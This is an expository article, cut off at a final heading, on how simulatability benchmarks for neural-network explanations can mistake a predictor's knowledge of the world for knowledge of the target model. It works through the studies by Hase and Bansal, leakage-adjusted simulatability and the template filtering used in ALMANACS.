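# Objective and model-specific questions in benchmarks for explanations of neural networks

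## How knowledge of the world can pass for knowledge of a model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, with few hand-written rules. Language models are neural networks that read and write text, and they can have many billions of these numbers. A person can learn almost nothing about why a network gave a particular answer by looking at the numbers, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations. Some list the input words that most influenced a decision, some describe what a part of the network responds to, and some ask a language model to explain its own answer. These explanations differ so much that they are hard to compare directly. A common solution is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the network will do next.

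Suppose a network sorts film reviews into positive and negative. This network is the *target model*, the one to be explained. The *explainer* is the method that produces the explanation, which here lists the five words that most influenced the verdict on each of twenty sample reviews. The *predictor* is the person or model who reads these lists and then forecasts the target's verdicts on a hundred new reviews. *Simulatability* is how well the predictor forecasts the verdicts, and how much the explanation improves the forecasts. If 78 forecasts match, that figure means little alone, because the opinion in most film reviews is obvious and a predictor could match many verdicts without the lists. Experimenters therefore run a *no-explanation control*, in which the same predictor gets the same reviews and sample verdicts without the lists. If 74 forecasts match in the control, the lists have added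 four percentage points.

Published protocols follow this outline with small differences. In *ConSim* (2025), a framework for testing explanations based on human-readable concepts, the predictor receives a description of the task, studies examples of the target's predictions, and then forecasts the target's outputs on new samples. The score is the share it gets right. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor forecast the same outputs twice, first without the explanation and then with it, so that only the explanation changes.

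Simulatability is used as a proxy for *faithfulness*, which is harder to measure. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what produced the model's answer. Writers disagree on how the two are related. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanation methods, reason that a totally faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate prediction on new inputs, which makes simulatability a necessary condition for such an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model as the judge. If simulatability is a necessary condition, failure to improve predictions counts against an explanation, but success is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation can improve predictions for reasons unrelated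 to the target model.

### The calculus lesson

Mills and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical test made up entirely of calculus problems, which the target model usually solves correctly. The explainer writes a good exposition of calculus instead of examining the target. A predictor who reads it solves more of the problems, forecasts that the target will give the same solutions, and scores better than before, even though the explainer knows nothing about the target's internals. This is the *world-knowledge confound*, in which knowledge of the subject looks like success in explaining the model.

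For yes/no questions the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let the target answer correctly with probability *a*. Let the predictor's own answer be correct with probability *p*, lucky guesses included, and let the predictor hand in that answer as the forecast. Assume for now that the two make their errors independently. With only two possible answers, the forecast matches the target's answer when both are right or both are wrong, so

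match rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

Now a lesson raises *p* by an amount *d*. The first term grows by *da* and the second shrinks by *d*(1 − *a*), which leaves

gain = *da* − *d*(1 − *a*) = (2*a* − 1)*d*.

Suppose the target is right nine times in ten and the lesson lifts the predictor from 0.60 to 0.95. Before the lesson the match rate is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. Afterwards it is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The predictor has gained 28 points and has learned nothing about the target. The same lesson has quite different effects on other targets:

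| Target's accuracy *a* | Match rate before (*p* = 0.60) | Match rate after (*p* = 0.95) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.86 | +0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.68 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.32 | −0.14 |

At *a* = 0.5 the gain is zero, because the correct answer then carries no information about the target's answer. Below that, learning the subject makes the forecasts worse. A target with an accuracy of one half can still be predictable. It might get every question about integrals wrong and every question about derivatives right, and an explanation that described this pattern would improve the forecasts a great deal.

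The no-explanation control does not prevent this error. It correctly measures the 0.58 that the predictor achieves with its prior knowledge, but the predictor learns the calculus from the explanation, so all 28 points of improvement are attributed to the explainer. Splitting the score by whether the target was right would reveal the problem. The match rate rises from 0.60 to 0.95 on the questions that the target answers correctly, but falls from 0.40 to 0.05 on the tenth that it gets wrong. The calculus lesson makes the predictor worse on questions where the target departs from the textbook, and the average hides this because such questions are few.

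### What the independence assumption hides

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the same expression as a baseline for the overlap that two observers of known accuracy would show by chance. A higher overlap is evidence that they make errors on the same items, as real pairs often do. If *c* is the covariance between the two successes (the probability that both are right minus the product *pa*), the match rate becomes *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + 2*c*. In the worked example, the match rate can lie anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70 before the lesson and from 0.85 to 0.95 after it, depending on how the errors line up. The gain could therefore be as small as 0.15 or as large as 0.45. It is positive throughout this range, so the confound remains even if the successes are not independent, but the two accuracies no longer determine its size.

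Treating the predictor's errors as independent of the model's is a tolerable approximation when the predictor is a person, but probably a poor one when a language model predicts another language model. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks and found that the networks shared errors with one another even more than people did. The overlap between networks and people was close to chance in two of the experiments. Language models also seem to share errors with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to three models and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work reports among human forecasters.

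When a question has more than two options, two models can both be wrong and still give different answers, but this happens less often than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on its test, failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

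A predictor can benefit from this without being designed to. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model predictors a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanation and no examples of the target's behaviour. They balanced the test items so that the target was right on exactly half, which is the *a* = 0.5 row of the table. A predictor that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets the predictors scored above 0.7, which requires reproducing at least 40% of the target's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). So balancing removes the reward for knowing the truth but still rewards predictors for making the usual mistakes. Poché and colleagues still recommend over-sampling the target's errors, which seems right because it removes the largest shortcut, though not every one. Their predictors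 were fairly small models (up to 15 billion parameters) working without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones might make more use of the explanations.

### Objective and model-specific are not opposites

A fair test need not avoid questions with correct answers, because whether a question is objective is separate from whether it is model-specific. An *objective question* has a correct answer fixed by the world or logic, whatever any model outputs. A *model-specific question* is one whose right answer, as a statement about the target model, varies between models because they answer it differently. A question can have both properties, one of them, or neither.

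The question "Is Paris the capital of France?" is objective but hardly model-specific, because nearly every language model will answer yes. Anyone who knows the capital can predict a model's answer without knowing anything about the model.

"Is 1,001 a prime number?" is just as objective (the answer is no, since it is 7 × 11 × 13). But if one model says yes and the others say no, the target's answer depends on which model it is, and a predictor with good arithmetic will be wrong about the model that says yes. Models do make errors that others don't, despite the evidence of shared errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited English translations by four models from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It found 150 passages with at least one major error, and in 132 of them only one of the judged translations had such an error. This count probably overstates how often only one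 model errs, because the audit judged only translations that it had already flagged as outliers, 278 out of a possible 600 for those passages.

Models can all agree on a moral question. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, asked 28 models about 687 clear-cut situations, such as one in which a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. Most models chose what common sense recommends. When all of them do, the question isn't model-specific. Whether it is objective depends on one's view of ethics (a moral realist would say it is), but a person can predict the answer without settling that. Ordinary moral knowledge is as good a basis for the prediction as calculus is for predicting a model's answer to an integral. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of how models yield to pressure, separates agreement from correctness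 by counting an item as one of consensus when at least seven of nine models give the same answer, whether or not that answer matches the benchmark's label.

Models also respond differently to some dilemmas. Suppose a user with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will *definitely* halve the company's IT costs. One model may comply, while another may insist on the caveats. This request comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), which used about 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. Twelve leading models diverged markedly on more than 70,000 of them.

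Models can give the same answers even on contested subjects. Scherrer and colleagues tested models on 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and found that most were uncertain, but several commercial models had clear preferences and tended to share them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models problems of allocating organs, and in several contested cases most models sided against the human majority. In those cases, someone predicting a model's answer would often have been right by consulting another model, but wrong by consulting human opinion. Some researchers go further and claim that language models answer open-ended requests in general alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the evidence for this, because 20% to 32% of paired responses expressing different ideas already pass the similarity threshold behind the claim, but it leaves the claim itself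 open. Choosing a controversial topic is therefore not enough to make a question model-specific, and someone who wants such questions has to ask several models and count how many give each answer.

### Where a right forecast can come from

Knowledge of the subject is only one of several ways to arrive at a matching forecast. The main ones are these:

- Knowledge of the world. The predictor works out the true or sensible answer and bets that the target gives it too.
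- The input text. A review that opens by calling the film a waste of two hours gives the verdict away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) treats guessing from the input as a flaw in the raw score and subtracts the success of a predictor that sees the input alone.
- Knowledge of how models in general behave. Contracts often give a familiar word a special meaning, and a model that hasn't seen the definition may fall back on the usual one. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave a small model the answer key to questions of this kind, and it could rank them by how likely larger models were to get them wrong.
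- The target's observed behaviour. The predictor has seen earlier answers from this target and extends the pattern.
- The target's internals. The predictor draws on the network's adjusted numbers, or on its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

The first three would serve equally well for some other target, so success that rests on them isn't evidence of having explained this one. And any of the five can reach the predictor through the explanation itself. An explainer may teach the subject, point to a telling phrase in the input, remark on what language models tend to do, summarise the target's past answers, or report something it found inside the network. In each case the score rises over the no-explanation control. (An explanation can also state the target's answer outright. *Label leakage*, as this is known, delivers information that really is about the target,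 but the predictor needs to understand nothing in order to copy it.)

Model-specific questions weaken the sources that all targets have in common, but a predictor can still rely on observed behaviour, because answers that vary between models can be regular within one. Suppose a target answers yes to 80 of 100 dilemmas on which other models are evenly divided. A predictor who notices this habit and always forecasts yes will be right 80 times without understanding any of the dilemmas. Subtler habits also help prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that where the guidance for models is ambiguous, Claude models consistently prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. Someone who has learned such a preference from a few dozen answers can apply it to a new dilemma and will often be right.

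Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the explanation claims to be. A description of a model's habits is knowledge of that model, and it is often what a user needs, for example to decide whether to rely on the model. But if the explainer claims to have read the network's activations, the relevant measure is *privileged information*, which can be obtained from the model's internal state but not from its input text or from querying it. A forecast that could have been made from the model's past answers is no evidence of such information. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures for putting a list in order. They work by different steps but always return the same result, so a person who has watched either of them sort a few lists can forecast its output on every future list without knowing which of the two is running.

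## Objective questions with statistical corrections in two studies from 2020

One way to address the world-knowledge confound is to keep questions that have correct answers but adjust the sample or the score so that knowing those answers gives no advantage. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill worked on two studies that took this approach in 2020. One used people as predictors and adjusted the sample, while *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* used a language model as the predictor and adjusted the score.

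### A test in which the model is wrong half the time

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked students to predict the outputs of small neural networks on two tasks. In one task the network sorted excerpts from film reviews into positive and negative. In the other it read records of individuals and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both tasks come with an answer key, and the networks agreed with it on 81% of the reviews and 83% of the records. The students saw explanations from one of five methods:

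- LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs on variations of the input. Students saw five features with their weights.
- Anchor looks for a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network nearly always makes the same prediction.
- Prototype is a network that classifies an input by its likeness to stored typical cases, and the explanation shows the most similar case. It therefore explains its own predictions, not those of a separate network.
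- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- Composite combines the other four.

Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In the *forward* test, a student studied 16 examples with their correct labels and the network's predictions, then forecast the network's predictions on 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the forecasts on the same new inputs. In the *counterfactual* test, the student saw an input, its correct label and the network's prediction, then forecast the prediction on an edited version of the input. The student did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

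Both designs guard against label leakage. Three earlier studies had asked people to forecast the very cases that the explanations described. This makes the task trivial for a method like LIME, whose explanation includes the network's predicted output. In the forward test the explained examples and the test cases are different, and in the counterfactual test the explanation concerns a prediction that the student has already seen. (Mills and colleagues later kept explanations of the test cases from the predictor in ALMANACS for the same reason.)

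To control for the world-knowledge confound, Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that correct positives, correct negatives, false positives and false negatives were equally common. This is the *a* = 0.5 case from the earlier table. A student who always gave the true label would match the network 81% of the time on an ordinary sample of reviews, but only half the time on the balanced sample. A student who always said "positive" would also match it half the time on the balanced sample.

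Balancing matters most for the income records. Students can already tell a good review from a bad one, but they may not know what distinguishes high earners in the data. LIME's weights show which features raised the network's prediction, and since the network is usually right, students also learn something from them about who actually earns more than $50,000. On an unbalanced sample, that knowledge alone could improve their forecasts.

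The results come from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a new dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses (1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual). The table shows accuracy before explanations and the change after them, in percentage points with 95% intervals. It groups the same responses once by task and once by test.

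| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7 ± 7.1 | 70.7 ± 7.0 | 69.7 ± 6.2 | 63.1 ± 7.9 |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
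| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are significant at the usual 5% level: LIME on the income records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Both are weak evidence, because twenty comparisons with no real effect would produce about one such result by chance, and neither meets the threshold of 0.0025 that a strict correction would require. The null results are weak evidence too. With intervals of roughly 8 to 13 points either way, the study would probably not detect a five-point improvement. Hase and Bansal advise caution because of the wide intervals.

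Students also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would forecast correctly. On the film reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. An experimenter with only these ratings would have learned little about which explanations helped.

### What balancing leaves in place

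Before they saw any explanation, the students matched the network in about 70% of forward cases, well above the 50% they would get by knowing only the correct labels. Some of this accuracy probably came from the 16 examples, which showed them how the network behaved. Some may have come from the wording of the inputs. One review in the study calls a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". Its correct label is positive, but the network classified it as negative, and "cynical" had the largest negative weight among the words that LIME listed. Someone who suspects that a small network relies on single words could have guessed this error without an explanation.

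A short calculation shows what balancing cancels. Let *r* be the share of forecasts that agree with the answer key on questions the target gets right, and *w* the same share on questions it gets wrong. With two options, a forecast on a question that the target gets wrong matches the target only if it departs from the key. On a balanced sample, therefore,

match rate = ½*r* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*r* − *w*).

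The students' 70% means that *r* was about 39 points higher than *w*, so they departed from the answer key much more often where the network did. If an explanation teaches the subject matter and raises *r* and *w* by the same amount, the match rate stays the same, which is the purpose of balancing. But if it raises *r* by 0.30 and *w* by only 0.10, the match rate rises by 0.10, although the predictor has learned nothing about the network. This could easily happen, because a lesson tends to help most with ordinary questions, which the network usually gets right too. The published results average over both kinds of question, so they don't show which of the two shares changed.

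Shared errors between language models can make *r* − *w* large from the start. Kim and colleagues mention an extreme case in which two models with no publicly stated relationship, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The two models agreed even more often overall.

In the counterfactual test, half of the edited inputs get the same prediction as the original and half get the opposite one, so a student cannot do well by just repeating the original prediction. However, the test edits reviews by swapping words at random and does not label the edited reviews, so it cannot balance them by whether the network is correct. If an edit makes a review sound worse and the network's prediction changes accordingly, a student can predict the change by reading the review. Prototype's gain of 9.5 points comes from this test, which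 protects less against students' use of world knowledge.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish between understanding the correct answers, the model's answers and the model's errors, and place Hase and Bansal's study among the tests of whether people understand the model's answers. When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who knows two of these can work out the third. A student who knows the correct answers can therefore get better at predicting the model's answers only by getting better at spotting its errors. Chen, Feng and colleagues also argue, with a formal proof, that explanations derived from the model cannot improve a person's understanding of its errors unless the person has some intuition about the task. If they are right, a student who succeeds on a balanced test may still be combining world knowledge with information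 from the explanation about the network.

### How leakage-adjusted simulatability works

Hase and Bansal could separate explanations from test cases because their explanations described a network's general behavior. This is harder with a free-text explanation of a single answer, since a sentence that justifies an answer usually reveals it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* includes an example question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A predictor can predict "exhaustion" from that sentence without seeing the question.

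The study used two sets of questions with three options each. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. SNLI gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The target models were versions of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They answered 67% to 69% of the CommonsenseQA questions and about 88% of the SNLI questions correctly. Another T5-Base, called the simulator, learned to predict the target's answers. During training, the researchers sometimes hid the question or the explanation at random, so that a single simulator could predict from both or from either one alone.

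The calculation of the leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, has four steps.

1. For each case, record 1 if the simulator's forecast from the question and explanation matches the target's answer, and 0 if it does not. Subtract the same record for the forecast from the question alone, which is the *input-only baseline*. The difference is 1 if the explanation helped, −1 if it misled and 0 if it changed nothing.
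2. Look at the forecast from the explanation alone. If it matches the target's answer, the case counts as leaking. This yes/no variable is the *leakage indicator*.
3. Average the differences over the leaking cases to get LAS₁, and over the non-leaking cases to get LAS₀.
4. Take the plain average of the two: LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. When the simulator sees the explanations, its accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.95 on those 80 cases and falls from 0.65 to 0.60 on the other 20. Its total number of matches rises from 69 (56 + 13) to 88 (76 + 12), a raw gain of 0.19. The LAS is ½(0.25 − 0.05) = 0.10, because it weights the two groups equally.

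Weighting the two groups equally reduces the influence of leaking explanations but does not remove it. In the example, the leaking group contributes +0.125 to the score and the non-leaking group −0.025, so the score is positive only because of explanations that gave the answer away. Equal weighting also makes the score sensitive to a handful of cases. One non-leaking case in the example counts as much as four leaking ones. Human explanations, as estimated with the simulator, leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI. At the SNLI rate, one non-leaking case counts as much as 32 leaking ones.

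The four researchers do not consider leakage a fault in itself, since good explanations often reveal the answer. They group cases by leakage to estimate what the rest of the explanation contributes.

### Results on CommonsenseQA and SNLI

The study compared explanations written by people with four kinds written by models. A *reasoning* model writes its explanation from the question alone, while a *rationalizing* model is also given the answer to justify. Each type has a joint design, in which one network is trained both to answer and to explain, and a separate design, in which one network writes explanations and another takes them as input before choosing an answer. In the separate rationalizing design, the first network writes an explanation for every option, and the second uses these explanations to choose the best option. The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% intervals, and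 the simulator's plain accuracy when given both the question and the explanation.

| Explanations from | SNLI, LAS | SNLI, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, LAS | CommonsenseQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1% |
| Reasoning, joint | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1% |
| Rationalizing, joint | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3% |
| Reasoning, separate | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2% |
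| Rationalizing, separate | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5% |

The adjustment changes the ranking. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator is most accurate (92.3%) with the joint rationalizing model, but that model's LAS is indistinguishable from zero. On SNLI, the simulator correctly predicts 94% of the joint reasoning model's answers, yet the LAS is almost −16, because the few explanations that don't leak the answer tend to mislead the simulator and have a large effect on the score. The researchers conclude that the separate rationalizing model's explanations come close to human ones on both datasets.

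The scores vary with the set-up. When the researchers retrained everything from different random starting points, the joint reasoning model's score on SNLI rose from −15.8 to −5.6 and −4.7, although the ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same. When they used the language model RoBERTa-Large instead of T5-Base as the simulator on SNLI, the score for human explanations fell from 4.3 to −1.1, with an interval of ±2.7 points.

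To check whether the simulator can reasonably substitute for a person, three of the researchers did its task on 600 cases, giving 1,800 responses. They agreed with it about leakage on 468 cases (78%), and most of the disagreements involved explanations that gave away the answer to a person but not to the simulator. Agreement on whether the explanation helped was much weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.29. In 159 cases, the explanation corrected a wrong forecast by the simulator. It corrected the human judge's forecast in only 50 of these cases and made no difference in 104. The researchers think this is because people could often forecast the answer from the question alone when the simulator could not.

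Crowd workers' ratings did not correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone, so raters apparently preferred explanations that leaked the answer.

Later tests of the metric confirm that leaking the answer can still raise an explanation's score. In *RORA* (2024), Jiang, Lu and colleagues compared useful explanations with empty ones on questions that have correct answers. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the useful explanation gives facts such as that people can ride horses, and the empty one says only that the answer is true. On the yes/no questions, the LAS of the empty explanations is undefined because every case counts as leaking, which leaves no non-leaking group to average. On a set of CommonsenseQA questions with more detailed human explanations, restating the answer got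 an LAS of 0.506, compared with 0.365 for the human explanations. A restated answer pushes the simulator's accuracy towards 100%, and averaging over groups cannot correct for that. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) had already warned that the averaging could fail when leakage is frequent.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, found the same weakness with explanations that merely turn the question and answer into a statement, such as that mushrooms can stay fresh in the refrigerator. They therefore measure what an explanation adds to such a statement. Jiang and colleagues instead use a small model to find the words that give the answer away, replace those words with variants that fit other answers, and train an evaluator to ignore the difference. On the CommonsenseQA questions, the restated answer scores 0.025 on their measure and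 the human explanation scores 1.30.

### The calculus lesson under LAS

Solving the leakage problem would not remove the world-knowledge confound. Take the calculus lesson from the worked example above, which raised the match rate from 0.58 to 0.86, and suppose that each question has a yes/no answer. The input-only baseline subtracts only the 0.58, just as the no-explanation control did. The lesson doesn't contain the answers to particular questions, so a forecast from the lesson alone is a guess that will match the target about half the time. The leakage indicator therefore labels about half of the cases as leaking by chance. If the lesson helps equally in the leaking and non-leaking groups, each shows a gain of 0.28 and the LAS is also 0.28, so the adjustment removes none of the lesson's effect.

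This could have happened in the experiments, because LAS does not balance cases by correctness and the targets were right far more often than wrong. With three options and independent errors, an explanation that raised the simulator's own accuracy by ten points would raise its match rate by about eight points on SNLI and five on CommonsenseQA. Nobody knows how much of the measured scores came from this effect. But the 104 cases in which an explanation helped the simulator and made no difference to a person would be expected if explanations often supplied common sense that a small language model lacked. The drop to −1.1 with RoBERTa-Large would also fit if that model already had the knowledge the human explanations supplied, though the researchers do not settle on a cause.

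The scores for human explanations clearly show the confound. They measure how much an explanation helps the simulator predict the labels that people gave, which serve as the correct answers on these datasets. There is no neural network whose behaviour the explanation could describe. The 14.7 points on CommonsenseQA therefore reflect how well human explanations teach the simulator the correct answers, and a model's explanations could reach "human level" by teaching equally well.

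Some later work treats this as the measure's purpose. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) describes LAS as a measure of "improvement in task performance", and a variant called Rationale Quality uses the correct answers in place of the target's. This suits someone who wants explanations that help people solve problems, but a high score is then little evidence of how the target reached its answer. The measure in *RORA* has the same limitation because it is based on new information that supports the answer, and a good calculus lesson contains a lot of such information.

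Hase has since tried a stricter way of choosing questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a language model to write out reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answers to related questions. The baseline simulator sees the model's original answer but not its reasoning. They select related questions on which the simulator and the model disagree about the correct answer, so that the simulator cannot succeed by relying on its own knowledge. Training improved the simulator's accuracy on these questions by about two points.

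This removes more of the simulator's prior knowledge than balancing does, but reasoning can still get credit for teaching the simulator a fact. All of their questions have two options, so whenever the simulator and the target disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the target is right, reasoning that teaches the simulator the relevant fact will change its forecast to match the target's answer.

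## How ALMANACS builds questions without correct answers

ALMANACS, which Mills and colleagues released in December 2023 and last revised in February 2025, uses questions without correct answers, whereas both studies from 2020 kept questions with correct answers and tried to cancel the influence of those answers. In ALMANACS, the target model answers yes or no to questions about odd, invented situations, and no fact about the world is supposed to settle the answer. An explanation therefore can't help a predictor by teaching it the subject, as a calculus lesson might for calculus questions, at least not in the obvious way.

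The questions cover twelve safety-relevant topics, including ethical reasoning and the behaviour of advanced AI systems. The targets are two small open language models, Flan-Alpaca-GPT4-XL with about 3 billion parameters and Vicuna-7B with about 7 billion. For each question, Mills and colleagues record the probability the target assigns to "yes" rather than "no", and the predictor must forecast it. Probabilities of 0.52 and 0.97 both favour "yes", but they count as different answers.

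### From 6,812 templates to fifteen per topic

GPT-4 wrote the questions as templates. Each template is a short scenario with five gaps, called slots, and a list of fifteen phrases for each slot, so it can produce 15⁵ = 759,375 different questions. GPT-4 wrote 6,812 templates, about 568 per topic, and Mills and colleagues discarded most of them in two rounds.

In the first round, ALMANACS sampled 32 questions from each template, put them to the target model and dropped the template if the answers varied little. Someone who had seen a few answers to such a template could predict the rest without any explanation. A sample of 32 is enough to find templates on which the target's answers hardly vary, but it will often miss rare exceptions. If the target departs from its usual answer on one question in fifty, about half of samples this size will contain no exception (0.98³² ≈ 0.52).

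The second round removed templates that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, could predict. Logistic regression gives each feature of a question a weight, adds up the weights to get a total *z*, and turns *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For each topic, Mills and colleagues kept the fifteen templates on which this method did worst, roughly one in 38, which left 180 across all twelve topics. They chose templates separately for each target, so the two targets get different sets of questions.

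Each of the chosen templates supplies 500 training questions and 50 test questions, for a total of 90,000 training and 9,000 test questions per target. Some of the phrases that fill the slots appear only in the test questions.

Both rounds of filtering make it harder to predict the target's answers by extending a pattern in its past answers. On an unfiltered set, a predictor could do so well this way that an explanation would add little.

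### A hospital dilemma

One of the ALMANACS templates concerns a dilemma in a hospital. The following template, invented for illustration, has the same form, with the five slots in braces:

> You are an AI system that runs a hospital during {an epidemic}. You have promised the last free ventilator to {a retired judge}, but {a pregnant nurse} arrives and needs it more urgently. {The head doctor} orders you to keep the promise. Moving the ventilator would {delay three operations}. Would you move it?

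A new phrase in any slot changes the premise. If the ventilator is promised to {a man who set fire to the ward last year}, keeping the promise rewards someone who endangered patients. If the order comes from {a hospital volunteer}, the AI system can ignore it with few consequences. If moving the machine would {cut the power to intensive care}, it could kill more people than it saves. A predictor who knows only that the target's answer to this template is usually yes will miss these changes.

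Some patterns in the answers involve two slots at once. Suppose that the target obeys people only in matters they understand. During an epidemic it defers to the head doctor and ignores the chief engineer, and during a power cut it does the reverse. Its answers to "Would you move it?" are then:

| | Head doctor gives the order | Chief engineer gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | No | Yes |
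| Power cut | Yes | No |

Logistic regression can't reproduce this table if its only features are the phrases in the slots. Let *b* be the contribution of everything else in the question, and let *e*, *c*, *d* and *g* be the weights of the epidemic, the power cut, the doctor and the engineer. The regression predicts "No" when the total is below zero. The two "No" cells require *b* + *e* + *d* < 0 and *b* + *c* + *g* < 0, which add up to 2*b* + *e* + *c* + *d* + *g* < 0. The two "Yes" cells require *b* + *e* + *g* > 0 and *b* + *c* + *d* > 0, which add up to 2*b* + *e* + *c* + *d* + *g* > 0, so no set of weights can produce all four answers.

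A person could state the rule in one sentence, and a predictor who read that sentence could fill in the table. This is the favourable case for choosing templates by difficulty, because the simple method fails and a good explanation succeeds. The predictor could also find the rule in the training answers, but the evidence there is thin. If all fifteen phrases in a slot were equally common, each would occur in about 33 of the 500 training questions, and a particular pair from two slots in only about two. (Holding phrases back for the test raises these figures somewhat.)

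The held-back phrases also make the test harder. If {a fire in the basement} and {the fire chief} occur only in test questions, a predictor with records of how the target treats doctors and engineers has none for fire chiefs, but the rule about competence still applies. Mills and colleagues included this shift between training and test to encourage faithful explanations, which should carry over to new premises better than a summary of past answers.

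However, the scenario around the slots stays the same, so the average training answer remains a sensible guess for any test question. An unfaithful explanation could also carry over to the test questions. For example, the statement that most language models would obey a competent official also applies to the fire chief, whether or not it describes how this target arrived at its answers.

### Why the predictor sees explanations only for training questions

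For a training question, the predictor has access to the question, the target's answer and the explanation. For a test question it gets the question alone. With *x* for a question, *y* for the target's answer and *e* for an explanation, the forecast has the form

ŷ = *P*(*x*_test; (*x*₁, *y*₁, *e*₁), …, (*x*₅₀₀, *y*₅₀₀, *e*₅₀₀)).

No explanation of the test question appears anywhere in this expression.

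ALMANACS prevents label leakage by never showing the predictor sentences that reveal the answer to a test question. Leakage-adjusted simulatability instead lets the simulator read such sentences and then tries to correct the score. The ALMANACS predictor does read them for training questions, but it already has the target's exact probability for those. The sentences can therefore improve a forecast only by providing information that applies to other questions, for instance that the target gives urgency more weight than promises.

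The drawback is that a purely local explanation gets no credit, even if it is accurate. For example, the word "retired" may have changed the target's answer on one question but have no effect on any other. Someone investigating that answer would want to know this, but it would not help a predictor with the test questions. The score therefore measures how well an explanation generalises as well as how accurate it is.

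An explanation of a training question can still teach the predictor something general, as the calculus lesson did. In ALMANACS, it would teach opinions, such as that saving a life outweighs keeping a promise, instead of facts. Whether this can inflate a score depends on how widely models share those opinions.

### How far the two targets differ

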